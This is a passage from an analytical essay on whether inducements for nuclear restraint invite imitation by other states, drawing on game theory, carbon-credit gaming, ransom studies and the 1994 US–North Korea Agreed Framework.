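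Benson and Wen give an example in which the payer loses 0.3 in an attack on an armed state and 0.1 in an attack on an unarmed one, and the state is equally likely to be motivated or normal. Suppose also that a motivated state values its weapons at 0.2, that the payer would lose 0.6 if such a state kept them, and that weapons cost a fifth of what they are worth in a war. The payer then offers 0.2 with probability 0.8 and attacks with probability 0.2. The state is armed half the time overall. A motivated state arms at least two-thirds of the time, and a normal state at most one-third.

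Normal states therefore benefit from the payer's uncertainty, because they receive the same offer as motivated states even when they have built nothing. This supports the fourth premise, since a government with no use for a bomb can be paid because the payer cannot rule out that it wants one.

Payment may not cause any of the arming. A normal state in this model receives the offer whether or not it has armed, so the money gives it no reason to build. The state sometimes arms because weapons would help it if the payer attacked. If the model is right, the behavior that critics blame on the payments comes partly from the threat of force that accompanies them.

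The possibility of payment comes with a risk of attack. In the example, the state's expected payment is 0.16 and its chance of being attacked is one in five. An unarmed state that would lose more than 0.8 in a war would therefore prefer that the payer left it alone. As in the inequality, the state is comparing an expected payment with an expected loss. Real governments, unlike the states in the model, can often open their sites to inspectors before the payer decides, and those that fear an attack more than they value a possible payment have good reason to do so.

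A state can get an offer through ambiguity only if the payer is seriously worried and the state doesn't value the bomb so highly that buying it off would cost too much. Benson and Wen think this explains why the United States made offers to North Korea in the 1990s but not to Israel or India. They chose the values for these countries after the outcomes were known, so the cases illustrate the model but don't test it. The model also includes only two governments, so the idea that a third state would copy a successful bluff is an extension of their argument.

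### Subsidies that attract polluters

Paying firms to pollute less can create a similar problem. *The Theory of Environmental Policy* (Baumol and Oates, 1975), a standard text, compares a tax on pollution with a subsidy for cutting it. Both give an existing firm the same incentive to cut another tonne, since doing so either saves the tax or earns the subsidy. But the subsidy raises profits, while the tax lowers them, so the subsidy can keep failing firms in business and draw new ones in. Total pollution may then rise even though each firm pollutes less.

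For example, suppose ten factories emit 10 tonnes each and a subsidy persuades each to cut its emissions to 6. Total emissions fall from 100 tonnes to 60. But if the extra profit attracts seven more factories that also emit 6 tonnes each, the total rises to 102. The nuclear equivalent would be third states starting weapons programmes because payment had made them more rewarding. The total rises this way only if newcomers can claim the subsidy and it covers the cost of setting up.

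In *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages* (2016), Harstad examines payments to the owner of something that a buyer wants to preserve, such as a tropical forest. An owner who expects an offer has a reason to keep the trees standing, but the buyer has no reason to pay while the owner is conserving them anyway. The owner may therefore have to cut down some of the forest before anyone pays to save the rest. Benson and Wen's payer likewise will not pay unless there is a real chance that the state has armed.

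### The factories that made more waste gas

Carbon markets provide a measured case of firms responding to such a payment. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas, HFC-23, that warms the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, factories could earn tradable credits for destroying this gas, through Joint Implementation in industrialised countries with emissions targets and through the Clean Development Mechanism in developing countries. Destroying it cost less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, while Clean Development Mechanism credits peaked above €24 in 2008. A factory could therefore profit by producing extra waste gas and destroying it.

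In a 2015 study reported in Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*, Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss examined whether Russian factories did this. They compared how much waste HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), another potent greenhouse gas, plants generated before and after they could earn credits for it. Waste of both gases rose dramatically without a corresponding rise in useful output. At one plant, waste SF6 rose from 2 per cent of useful SF6 output to 16.9 per cent.

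Schneider estimates that the plants received 28 million to 33 million excess credits. Yeo (2015), in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*, puts the total for the four Russian factories in the study at 54 million, so more than half of their credits may have been unearned. HaloPolymer had expected 7.5 million credits from destroying HFC-23 at its two plants between 2008 and 2012. The Moscow Times (2011) reported that by August 2011 it already had about 12 million, a fifth of the roughly 60 million credits earmarked for Russian projects. The newspaper added that there was no suggestion of impropriety.

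The timing strengthens the case that the credits caused the increase. Three of the projects removed safeguards from their documents in 2011 and raised their waste gas to unprecedented levels, according to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*. The fourth had never applied safeguards. An earlier study by Schneider, *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (2011), found a similar pattern in developing countries, where plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits.

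The overall effect in developing countries is disputed. According to Carbon Pulse, a later study by Resources for the Future, an American research institute, found that some projects had received too many credits and others too few, so the errors may have cancelled out. But it also found that some factories had increased production between 2001 and 2004, the years used to set the baseline for their credits. A state that installs centrifuges before talks so that it has more to give up would be doing much the same.

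### Where the parallel with states fails

The factories had almost ideal conditions for exploiting the payments. In terms of the inequality, payment was close to certain because the rules awarded credits for every tonne destroyed, creating and destroying the extra gas cost little, and there was no prospect of a military attack on the plant. A government considering a nuclear programme has no such payment rules to rely on and has to risk far more. The Russian case shows that firms will exploit a generous payment when doing so is easy and safe, but it gives little idea of how many states would do so when it is difficult and dangerous.

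The HFC-23 case also offers no evidence on whether payment would lead a state without a nuclear programme to start one, as Baumol and Oates's result about entry would predict. The measured increases came from factories that were already in business. Carbon Market Watch's *The Latest on HFC-23* explains that the developing-country scheme excluded production lines added later, so a company could not earn credits by adding one. The case therefore bears on whether a state that already has a programme would expand it to get a larger payment.

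The countries issuing credits also had less reason to be careful than a government that fears a bomb. Host countries issued 97 per cent of Joint Implementation credits without international oversight. A country normally had to give up one of its own emissions allowances for each credit it issued. This gave it a reason not to issue false credits, but the reason was weak for Russia, which had far more allowances than it needed. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, conclude that oversight by the host country alone is not enough. A payer in a nuclear deal would suffer if the other state cheated, and it can send inspectors and stop the payments.

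The remaining difference makes the nuclear case more dangerous. If a state builds an enrichment plant to attract a payment that never comes, it still has the plant and engineers who know how to run it. A factory's extra waste gas is gone once burned, and the harm comes from the emissions that somebody else makes using the false credit. Even if far fewer states than factories respond to the incentive, each state that does may become able to carry out its threat.

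## Whether other states conclude that they would be paid

Before a government spends money on a plant in the hope of payment, it has to judge how likely it is to be paid. The objection assumes that seeing another state paid will raise that estimate.

### What outsiders can see

Some payments are much easier to notice than others. Reardon points out that the United States settles nuclear disputes with allies more quietly than disputes with adversaries. American officials negotiated with South Korea in the 1970s mostly in private, without public threats or sanctions, and he thinks scholars have neglected the case because there was so little to observe. Third states therefore learn mostly from public disputes, such as the one with North Korea. A friendly government considering whether to bargain with the United States would learn more from deals with other allies, but it is less likely to hear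 about them.

Secret payments sometimes become public. In the 1980s the Reagan administration sold arms to Iran so that Iran would use its influence to free American hostages in Lebanon, and the scandal broke in late 1986. Jenkins (2018) recounts this case in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a review for the RAND Corporation, and also reports that some terrorists believed hostage rescues and escapes were disguised deals. A government can therefore get a reputation for paying even when it has refused.

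The largest inducements in nuclear diplomacy are hard to hide, because a reactor takes years to build and legislatures often have to approve the money. Other states therefore probably observe most of the big deals. It is much less certain that they expect the same for themselves.

### The chain-store game

Game theorists have studied this question through a story about a chain store with branches in twenty towns. In each town, one local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. The rivals decide in turn, each knowing what happened in the earlier towns. If a rival stays out, it earns 1 and the chain earns 5 in that town. If it enters, the chain can either share the market, so that both earn 2, or start a price war, so that both earn nothing. Common sense suggests that the chain should fight the first few entrants to deter the rest.

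The game theorist Reinhard Selten showed that this doesn't work if everyone knows all the payoffs and reasons perfectly. In the twentieth town the chain has no later rival to deter, so it shares the market and earns 2 rather than fighting and earning 0. The twentieth rival foresees this and enters. In the nineteenth town the chain's only reason to fight would be to deter the twentieth rival, who will enter anyway, so the chain shares again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town. All twenty rivals enter, and the chain earns 40 instead of the 100 it would earn if they all stayed out.

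Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, called the gap between this reasoning and plausible behavior "disturbing" and thought that explaining what people really do required a theory of limited rationality. He also warned against mistaking the story for a model of a real situation.

In the weapons case, sharing the market corresponds to paying a claimant, and a price war corresponds to refusing and bearing the consequences. In Selten's version, every claimant expects to be paid because it can work out from the payer's interests that the payer will pay. Earlier payments or refusals don't change that expectation. The objection therefore holds only if claimants are unsure about the payer and learn from what it does.

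### A small doubt about the payer

Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, credits two 1982 papers, one by David Kreps and Robert Wilson and one by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, with giving the case against appeasement a compelling form. Both papers drop the assumption that the rivals know exactly what the chain wants. The chain may be "tough", meaning that it enjoys price wars, and an ordinary chain can pretend to be tough by fighting.

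With Selten's payoffs, a rival earns 1 by staying out, 2 by entering if the chain doesn't fight, and nothing by entering if it does. It therefore stays out if it thinks the chance of a fight is more than one half. Suppose that two rivals remain and both think there is a one in four chance that the chain is tough. If ordinary chains never fought, the first rival would enter. But if an ordinary chain pretends to be tough by fighting a third of the time, the chance of a fight is 1/4 + (3/4 × 1/3), or one half, and the first rival no longer gains by entering.

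An ordinary chain is willing to fight because a fight raises the last rival's estimate of the chance that the chain is tough from one in four to one in two, and the rival may well then stay out. The fight costs the chain 2 now and may gain it 3 in the last town. If the chain shares the market even once, the last rival knows the chain is ordinary and enters.

The chance that the chain is tough must be at least one half to keep out the last rival. That threshold halves with each additional rival still to come, so it is a quarter with two left and an eighth with three. With all twenty still to come, a chance of about one in a million is enough to deter the first. A payer facing a long line of claimants could therefore protect itself by refusing early demands, even if nearly everyone suspected that it would rather pay, but a single payment would end that protection.

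This is the best theoretical support for the objection's second premise, but it relies on every claim being alike. The chain loses the same amount by refusing in each town, and fighting in one town doesn't make it less able to fight in the next.

### When refusing weakens the payer

Treisman drops the assumption that a state can keep fighting with the same losses each time. He models a central state that faces two challengers in turn. Each challenger can either submit and lose a stake s, or challenge. If the central state fights, each side loses c, and the central state wins the stake if it is strong and nothing if it is weak. The challengers think the central state is strong with probability r.

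If fighting does not exhaust the state, a weak state can deter the second challenger by being ready to fight the first, provided that

c ≤ s ≤ rc/(1 − r)

The lower limit ensures that a weak state gains at least as much from the second challenger's submission as it loses by fighting. The upper limit ensures that the second challenger would rather submit than risk a challenge. If c is 10 and r is 0.6, the limits are 10 and 15. With a stake of 12, the second challenger loses 12 by submitting and expects to lose 0.6 × 22, or 13.2, by challenging, so it submits.

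Now suppose the first fight depletes the state so much that winning a second would bring it only two-thirds of the stake. A second victory would then be worth 8 and cost 10, so even a strong state would not fight again, and the second challenger, knowing this, challenges. A strong state that fights the first challenger therefore earns 12 − 10 = 2 from the first and nothing from the second. If it concedes to the first challenger instead, it keeps its strength, the second challenger submits, and it earns 12.

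Even a strong state would concede in this situation, so the concession does not show that the state is weak. Treisman calls this "rational appeasement". It works only if the second challenger already thinks the state is more likely to be strong than weak, so a payer with a poor reputation cannot use it. For some stakes, the model allows either outcome, and which one occurs depends on beliefs that the theory does not explain.

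He illustrates the argument with Britain and Spain. Between 1895 and 1902 Britain gave way to the United States over the border of British Guiana, a Central American canal and the Alaskan frontier. It needed its forces elsewhere, including 300,000 troops in South Africa at the height of the Boer War. But in 1898, after Britain had retreated over Guiana, British and French expeditions met at Fashoda in Sudan. The Royal Navy mobilised and the French backed down.

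Spain under Philip IV fought wherever its ministers thought prestige was at stake. Its campaigns in Italy forced it to cut funding for its army in the Netherlands from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30, and the Dutch stepped up their attacks. Treisman chose these cases because they fit his theory, and he does not claim that they test it.

The model's main implication for third states is that they can infer little from a concession made at one level of cost and risk about what the payer would do at another. Treisman considers what others would learn if North Korea acquired nuclear weapons and the United States then appeased it. He writes that this might send "all sorts of dangerous messages", but would not show that Washington lacked the resolve to face states without nuclear weapons. That is not very reassuring for nonproliferation, because a government could conclude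 that it should get the weapon first and negotiate afterwards.

Inducements also use up some of the payer's strength, unlike the concessions in the model. A payer that supplies reactors, money and troops to one claimant has less left for the next. A third state that sees a large payment might reasonably conclude that the payer is willing to pay again but now lacks the resources.

### Governments facing several separatist groups

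A government with several discontented minorities is in much the same position as the chain store, since each group can watch how the government treats the others. In *Building Reputation*, Walter (2006) used data on separatist movements between 1956 and 2002 to see whether governments behave accordingly. She found that they were significantly less likely to accommodate a movement if the country had many ethnic groups and if the land that might come into dispute later was valuable. She also found that governments which refused one challenger were less likely to face another.

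Walter's later book, *Reputation and Civil War*, adds laboratory experiments on undergraduates and studies of Indonesia and the Philippines. She argues that the Indonesian government fought in East Timor and Aceh to show the country's other minorities that trying to secede would bring them heavy losses.

Her finding about when governments refuse suggests they fear that conceding to one group will encourage others, but they could be wrong. Only the finding about later challenges concerns what the other groups actually learn and so bears on the second premise.

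Other researchers dispute the evidence. The older data sets covered separatist movements incompletely and favoured highly mobilised or violent ones, so a government that quietly satisfied a peaceful movement might not appear in them. *SDM*, a paper that introduces a broader data set on self-determination movements, corrects for this bias and finds no support for Walter's claim that governments refuse to accommodate one group when they expect challenges from several others.

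A government may also refuse for reasons other than its reputation. *Why Do States Fight Some Secessionists but Not Others?* (Butt 2017) attributes the difference to external security. Secession causes a large, rapid shift in the balance of power between states, so a government with a dangerous neighbour may fight a movement whether or not other minorities are watching. A payer that refuses a nuclear demand may likewise be thinking about the claimant's neighbours rather than its own reputation.

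Bormann and Savun argue for a narrower version of the theory, in which only concessions made after fighting should encourage other groups. If the same holds for weapons, a payment made during a crisis would encourage more imitation than one negotiated calmly, even if both bought the same restraint. This would fit the earlier distinction between extortion and exchange, since a payment made under pressure looks more like surrender.

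Minorities within one country face the same government and often the same laws, while two states dealing with one payer may have much less in common. If researchers cannot agree that a concession to one minority leads others to expect the same, there is little reason to be confident that paying North Korea would lead, for example, a country in the Gulf to expect payment.

### Whether states judge one another by the past

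Several scholars of international crises doubt that past conduct matters much. In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer studied crises among the European powers before the First World War. He argued that governments tend to attribute an adversary's retreat to its situation rather than its character, so retreating rarely gives the adversary a reputation for weakness. Reardon cites Mercer's book and a 2002 study by Downs and Jones, which also found that states rely very little on information about one another's past behavior.

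Daryl Press reached a similar conclusion in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), which examines how leaders judged their opponents' threats before the Second World War and in the Cold War crises over Berlin and Cuba. He found that they looked at the opponent's current power and the interests it had at stake, and gave little weight to whether it had kept its word before. On his account, German leaders in 1939 based their view of Britain and France mainly on the military balance, not on the concessions at Munich. That would undercut the Munich analogy that critics of inducements rely on.

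Later statistical work gives more support to the view that reputation matters. In *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo found that states which had backed down in past disputes were more likely to face new challenges. They also argued that studies of crises can miss the effect, because reputation may already have influenced which states got into a crisis. That argument is relevant here because states choose whether to start a programme, or voice an interest in one, before any crisis. But their evidence concerns military disputes, which are far more common than payments for nuclear restraint.

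If Mercer and Press are right, paying one state would not encourage others to threaten to build, because a third state would not base its decision on what the payer gave somebody else. It would consider whether the payer had a strong interest in its restraint and the means to pay for it. Refusing earlier states would not protect the payer either, since a state whose bomb would plainly be a disaster for the payer could expect an offer even if the payer had turned down everyone before it. This is close to Selten's original result, in which every rival enters whatever the chain did earlier.

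Their work is less decisive about the willingness to pay that a payment may also reveal. They study whether governments believe threats of force, and a state can be willing both to fight and to pay. When a payer supplies a reactor, other states learn that it is prepared to supply reactors, that its legislature will tolerate the deal, and roughly how much restraint it expects in return. They could not easily work this out from the payer's power and interests. A payment can therefore show other states what is on offer without making the payer look weak.

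### What ransoms show

Researchers can test Reardon's suggestion that paying a ransom may invite more kidnapping, because there is much more data on payments in kidnappings than in nuclear diplomacy.

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, tested whether concessions lead to more kidnappings. They used a statistical model of how often kidnappings occur, in which the underlying rate can change at particular dates, and applied it to victims from three groups of countries. The first group was the United States and Britain, which say they do not pay. The second was the rest of the European Union. The third, which overlaps with the second, was ten countries with a reputation for paying, including France, Germany, Italy and Canada.

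Kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26 to 57 per cent more over the longer period 1978–2013. Brandt and his colleagues conclude that the United States and Britain prevented a large increase in kidnappings of their citizens by refusing to pay. They do not claim that refusal stopped kidnappers from taking Americans and Britons, who remain attractive to groups that want publicity.

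Jenkins, who has studied hostage-taking since the 1970s and has taken part in cases that ended in a ransom, doubts that refusing to pay deters kidnappers. The American policy of refusal dates from March 1973, when Palestinian gunmen in Khartoum killed two American diplomats hours after President Nixon said publicly that he would not give in to blackmail. In the database that Jenkins uses, kidnappers took Americans in 78 cases in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s (with one year missing) and 48 in the 2000s. One would expect a different pattern if the policy had been a strong deterrent.

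From 1970 to 2016 there were 356 American hostage cases, 149 British, 143 French and 108 German. The United States and Britain, which had the clearest policies of refusing to pay, had the most victims. But these totals do not adjust for how many people of each nationality kidnappers could reach, or for how many more Americans might have been taken hostage if the US government had paid.

Jenkins suggests that refusal might fail to deter kidnappers because they may not know the policy, may not believe it, or may want something else, such as publicity or a shield against air strikes. They also have some reason not to believe it. According to figures he takes from Brandt and his colleagues, kidnappers obtained concessions in 23.1 per cent of American cases between 1978 and 2000, compared with 20.2 per cent for the ten countries with a reputation for paying. After 2000, the American rate fell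 to 10.7 per cent, while the rate for the ten countries rose to 23.8 per cent. Jenkins thinks the high early American figure may include concessions by other governments as well as the secret American deals over Lebanon.

He also describes two studies that contradict Brandt and his colleagues. A 2015 study from West Point, the US military academy, found little sign that jihadist groups chose victims by nationality. It also found no discernible increase in kidnappings of French citizens, although the press often accused France of paying. A 2017 study by New America, a research institute, examined 1,185 Western hostages and found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. Policy did seem to affect hostages' chances of release. Jihadist groups freed eight in ten hostages from the European Union but only one in four Americans.

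These results may be less contradictory than they look. If kidnappers seize whichever foreigner is available, a French ransom could pay for the kidnapping of an American, and comparing nationalities would hide the effect. The West Point study allows for this possibility, but it would not explain the increases specific to each group of countries that Brandt and his colleagues found. States that bargain with a nuclear programme know which state they are asking to pay, so the uncertainty about nationality that complicates the ransom studies mostly disappears.

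Evidence that meeting kidnappers' demands encourages more kidnappings is clearer in individual countries. In September 1969 Brazilian guerrillas kidnapped the American ambassador, and Brazil released 15 prisoners to free him. Over the next fifteen months guerrillas kidnapped the Japanese consul general in São Paulo, the West German ambassador and the Swiss ambassador. The number of prisoners released rose to 40 for the German and 70 for the Swiss. In Argentina the government refused to bargain, so guerrillas turned to companies, which paid. Ransom demands there rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

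Jenkins accepts that there is stronger evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping than that refusal deters it. The objection to nuclear inducements depends only on the claim about encouragement, so on balance the ransom record supports the objection. Yet kidnapping continued in Uruguay, where the government refused to make concessions. By the mid-1970s it had declined in Brazil, Uruguay and Argentina alike. Jenkins attributes the decline mainly to the destruction of the groups responsible, often by brutal means, and thinks catching kidnappers does more to prevent the crime than any policy on payment.

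### Why weapons programmes differ from kidnappings

A small group of kidnappers can seize a diplomat, learn within weeks whether anyone will pay, and easily try again with a higher demand. A state that wants to sell a real nuclear programme may need a decade to build one, and by then the payer may have a new government with a different policy. The seller can't easily repeat the sale either, since it would have to rebuild what it gave up. Much of the imitation in the ransom record comes from groups that had already received a payment, or from their close allies, whereas the objection concerns states that have received nothing.

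The ransom evidence is therefore a poor guide to whether payment leads states to start real programmes. It may be a better guide to feigned interest, because a minister can hint at a bomb, see how Washington reacts, and hint again a year later. It may also be a better guide to how states that already run enrichment or reprocessing plants would respond.

### When one payment is a guide to the next

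Whether a third state expects to be paid too depends largely on how similar its case looks. Treisman rejects the idea that any retreat damages a state's reputation everywhere. But he thinks Margaret Thatcher had a point when she warned that failing to defend the Falklands might invite challenges in Gibraltar and Belize, because Britain's stakes in the three places looked similar. By the same reasoning, a payment to an isolated adversary with a secret reactor should do little to make an ally with an inspected power industry expect one. It should do more to raise the expectations of another adversary with a similar reactor and a similar ability to harm the payer's friends.

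American policy gives third states another reason to be cautious about comparing themselves with a state that was paid. In *The Reputation for Restraint*, Bélanger (2018) argues that Washington rarely treats states seeking nuclear weapons uniformly and that its officials debate these choices intensely. In his account, officials who oppose a preventive attack point to the state's record of restraint, and Washington generally reserves attacks for adversaries. If he is right, two states with the same centrifuges could get very different treatment, and a government that looked only at the payment to another state would misjudge its own position.

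However, how similar two states are is partly open to argument. A government that wants a reactor has a strong reason to emphasise what it shares with the state that received one, and its officials may come to believe that the two cases are alike. Reardon doubts that other states would expect a similar reward. That doubt may be justified for a government deciding whether to risk a weapons programme, but a government could decide to ask for a reward with a much weaker expectation of receiving it.

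What other states conclude also depends on whether the payment and the payer's reasons for it are public. If they see that a state was paid with a reactor, but not the intelligence that persuaded the payer to offer it, they may think that the recipient got it simply by making trouble. They can see that their own case is different if they know that the payer feared an imminent bomb. But disclosing this may not help the payer, because it also shows other states how much danger they would have to create.

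Other states learn more from a payment when many claimants remain, because that is when the payer has the most to gain from refusing. When only one or two remain, the payer has little reputation to protect, and each of them can expect an offer on the basis of the payer's interests alone. On Spaniel's estimate, several dozen states could build a bomb and have not, but far fewer could soon make a believable threat to do so. In the chain-store model, having fewer claimants left gives the payer less reason to refuse, but in practice it also limits how much the payer can lose by paying.

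## North Korea: what other states did after the 1994 deal

In October 1994 the United States agreed to arrange two nuclear power reactors and a yearly supply of oil for North Korea in return for a freeze on its plutonium programme. The payment was large and public, and within three months critics were telling the US Senate that other states would want the same. The later behaviour of those states is the best available test of the objection.

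### What each side promised and delivered

Under the Agreed Framework, which the two governments signed on 21 October 1994, North Korea promised to shut down its small graphite reactor at Yongbyon, stop building two larger ones, and not extract the plutonium from 8,000 used fuel rods. It also agreed to stay in the NPT, let IAEA inspectors monitor the freeze at once, and eventually dismantle the plants. But for about five years it could keep inspectors out of two waste sites that might have shown how much plutonium it had already separated.

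In return, the United States promised to organise the supply of two light-water reactors with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts. The target date was 2003, according to a summary by NTI, an American group that works on nuclear risks. Until the first reactor was ready, North Korea would receive heavy fuel oil to replace the energy it would lose by freezing its reactors, according to the agreement's text ("The World and Japan" Database, 1994). The Congressional Research Service (2002) lists 50,000 tons of oil for 1995 and 500,000 tons a year after that, while NTI lists 150,000 tons by October 1995. The United States also promised formal assurances against the use of nuclear weapons, and steps towards normal trade and diplomatic relations.

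South Korea and Japan agreed to pay most of the $4.5 billion cost of the reactors, the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported. An international consortium called KEDO managed the project. The United States contributed to the oil and sent food. According to the opening statement at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing five years after the deal, American aid since 1995 totalled almost $750 million.

North Korea received oil under the 1994 deal, but KEDO eventually abandoned both reactors unfinished. *The Debate over North Korea* (Cha and Kang 2004) records that KEDO did not hold the ceremony for the first pouring of concrete until August 2002. That October an American envoy, James Kelly, told officials in Pyongyang that Washington knew they had a secret programme to enrich uranium. They denied it, but the next day a more senior official defended North Korea's right to such a programme and said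 that his government considered the Agreed Framework void. KEDO stopped the oil shipments in December. North Korea expelled the inspectors the same month and announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003.

### What the critics predicted

Senator Don Nickles gave an early version of the objection in the Congressional Record (1995) for 5 January. He said the deal signalled to "would-be proliferators" that building a nuclear weapons complex in breach of the NPT was now the best way to get aid, political concessions and security assurances from the United States.

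Gary Milhollin, who directed a research project on nuclear arms control, made the case more fully to the Senate Armed Services Committee three weeks later. In *Testimony* (Milhollin 1995), he predicted that other states would learn to join the treaty, break it in secret and collect billions of dollars' worth of free energy. He was thinking mainly of Iran. The State Department had argued that the deal set no precedent for Iran, because nobody was asking Iran to shut anything down. Milhollin replied that, by this reasoning, Iran differed from North Korea only in that it wasn't blackmailing the United States "because it can't yet".

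He also thought Iran would demand the same exemption from special inspections that North Korea had obtained. The IAEA did not call for a special inspection in Iran in the years that followed, so his prediction was never tested.

By the end of the decade, critics in Congress worried more about North Korea itself. In 1999 the congressmen Benjamin Gilman and Christopher Cox spoke of "a cycle of extortion with North Korea", in which the same government would keep demanding payment. Victor Cha had much the same concern when the enrichment programme came to light. *Get the Message Right at APEC* (Cha 2002) warned that the hawks in the Bush administration would not pay North Korea to undo its latest violation, because the United States had already paid once over a suspected underground site in 1998–99.

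Cha did not oppose all payment. He thought reviving the Agreed Framework, with suitable inducements, might be appropriate if North Korea allowed inspections and dismantled its enrichment plants. In *Hawk Engagement and Preventive Defense on the Korean Peninsula*, he shares the hardliners' view of North Korea's intentions but argues for continued engagement. His position is close to the weak form of the objection that Reardon describes, since he wants to avoid paying an extorter. But his argument is about the state that was paid, and gives little reason to expect other states to imitate it.

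### What the freeze prevented

Defenders of the deal replied that without it North Korea would have produced a great deal of plutonium. The fuel rods held enough for four or five weapons, by Milhollin's own estimate, and the two unfinished reactors could have produced enough for another 25 to 30 a year. If the reactors had started on schedule by early 1997 and run until the end of 2002, North Korea would have had material for 150 to 180 bombs. That is an upper limit, since the schedule might well have slipped, but even a fraction would have been a large arsenal. William Cohen, the defense secretary, said in 1998 that without the agreement North Korea would already have had "a number of nuclear weapons", according to the Carnegie Endowment (1998).

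Milhollin did not dispute the value of the freeze, but he thought it was perverse to give North Korea light-water reactors in exchange, since they also make plutonium. He calculated that the new reactors could yield enough plutonium for about 70 bombs a year, more than twice the output of the reactors they replaced, if North Korea refuelled them more often than power generation required. North Korea would first have had to adapt its reprocessing plant to the new fuel, and American officials pointed out that it had promised not to reprocess at all.

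In a memo that Senator Paul Simon placed in the Congressional Record, James Laney, the American ambassador in Seoul, argued that offering North Korea reactors set no precedent because South Korea's willingness to provide one was unique. Washington had at first refused to supply reactors because North Korea could not pay for them. The offer became possible only in mid-1994, when South Korea volunteered to provide one as "an investment in Korea, by Korea". Laney added that North Korea's "unenviable position in the world" made it an unlikely model for others.

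His point about South Korea is strong, because few governments that might consider imitating North Korea have a rich neighbour that hopes to reunite with them and would then own the reactors.

Laney also defended the deal by arguing that it did not reward North Korea merely for obeying the NPT, because North Korea gave up reactors and fuel plants that the treaty allowed. This may reassure people who dislike paying a state that breaks its promises, but it widens the precedent, because any NPT member with a reprocessing plant could ask to be paid for giving it up. Foster-Carter (2000), in *North Korea and Moral Hazard*, argued instead that the payments rewarded North Korea for freezing activity that was illegal under the treaty. On his reading, only a state prepared to break the treaty could follow the example. He still credited the deal with preventing a second Korean war.

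### Weapons programmes after 1994

If the critics were right, other states should have started or sped up weapons programmes after October 1994, at least some of them in the hope of being paid. Five states outside the deal are the main candidates.

| State | What began or sped up | Usual explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Libya | Decided in July 1995 to revive its centrifuge programme | Ambitions dating from the 1970s; fear of Israel and the United States |
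| Iran | Organised work on warhead design from the late 1990s until 2003; centrifuge programme dated from 1985 | War with Iraq and Iraq's own bomb programme; later, fear of the United States |
| India | Tested weapons in May 1998 | Rivalry with China and Pakistan; domestic politics |
| Pakistan | Tested weapons later the same month | India's tests |
| Syria | Began building a secret reactor in about 2001, with North Korean help | Israel's nuclear arsenal |

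Libya and Iran gave the dates of their centrifuge programmes to the IAEA, and the Syrian date comes from American intelligence.

India and Pakistan are the easiest cases to dismiss as evidence that the deal encouraged nuclear threats. Both had been working on weapons for decades, and both tested them even though American law required sanctions if they did. A government hoping to be paid not to test would have threatened to test and waited for an offer.

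Libya's timing fits the critics' prediction best, since its decision came nine months after the Agreed Framework. But Libya and Iran bought their centrifuges in secret, and Syria hid its reactor. A state that wants to be paid to stop a programme has to let the payer know the programme exists. Secrecy does not rule out a plan to bargain, because a state might hide a plant until it works and then reveal it. But secrecy makes these programmes poor evidence of such a plan, particularly since each state had an enemy that gave it an ordinary reason to want a bomb.

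The supply of technology also explains some of the timing. Dalton notes that Pakistan's programme supplied technology to the bomb programmes of North Korea, Iran and Libya. Libya had wanted a weapon for two decades but made little progress before it found a seller in the 1990s. North Korea spread the technology to Syria by helping to build the reactor, a more direct route than setting an example.

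Some events count against the objection. At a hearing of the House International Relations Committee, one speaker listed the permanent extension of the NPT and the removal of all nuclear weapons from Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus among the successes of the Clinton years. These are weak evidence, however, because all three countries had committed to giving up the weapons before October 1994.

### The states that mentioned the payments

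At least one other state complained about the North Korean payments. Iraq's foreign minister, Mohammed Saeed al-Sahhaf, contrasted North Korea's rewards for refusing inspections with Iraq's treatment: "What do we get? We get nothing." The remark reached the Senate at third hand. Rolf Ekeus, who led the UN inspectors in Iraq, relayed it to the Washington Post, and Senator Nickles, who was attacking the deal, read it into the Congressional Record.

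Even so, the remark supports the premise that third states observe payments, and it shows that they can exaggerate them. Sahhaf credited North Korea with a $4 billion reactor, another couple of billion dollars and "unlimited oil deliveries". The deal actually capped the oil at 500,000 tons a year. Nickles valued the first delivery at about $4.7 million. If that was the price of the first 50,000 tons, a full year's supply would have cost around $47 million.

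Iraq was complaining about unequal terms, and the quoted words contain no threat to build a weapon. Iraq did not act on the comparison either. It had begun its weapons programme long before 1994, and after the 2003 invasion American investigators found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart it.

When Washington objected to Russia's agreement to complete a light-water reactor at Bushehr in Iran, Russia compared the sale to the American deal with North Korea. Senator Hank Brown raised the comparison at a hearing of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (1995). Robert Pelletreau of the State Department answered that North Korea was giving up an existing weapons infrastructure, whereas Iran would be gaining capabilities it lacked. Joseph Nye of the Defense Department compared proliferation to a staircase. He said North Korea had been on the final step, with enough used fuel for six bombs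 within six months, and that the deal sent it back down and "bought a decade". He said the Russian reactors would move Iran up a step or two.

Nye's distinction is sound as a defence of the deal. But if the United States organises reactors for a state close to having a weapon and tries to block them for a state much further away, other governments could see some reason to move closer to a weapon, which is the screening dilemma again.

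It is less clear that the deal caused the Russian sale. Moscow and Tehran had signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in August 1992, two years before the deal, and Russia's nuclear industry badly needed customers. The Korean reactors gave Russia a good argument for a sale it already wanted to make. Milhollin had foreseen that argument when he asked how Washington could expect Russia not to sell Iran the kind of reactor that North Korea was getting free. His fear that Bushehr would supply plutonium for bombs has not come true. Russia arranged to take back the used fuel, and the later crisis over Iran concerned enrichment.

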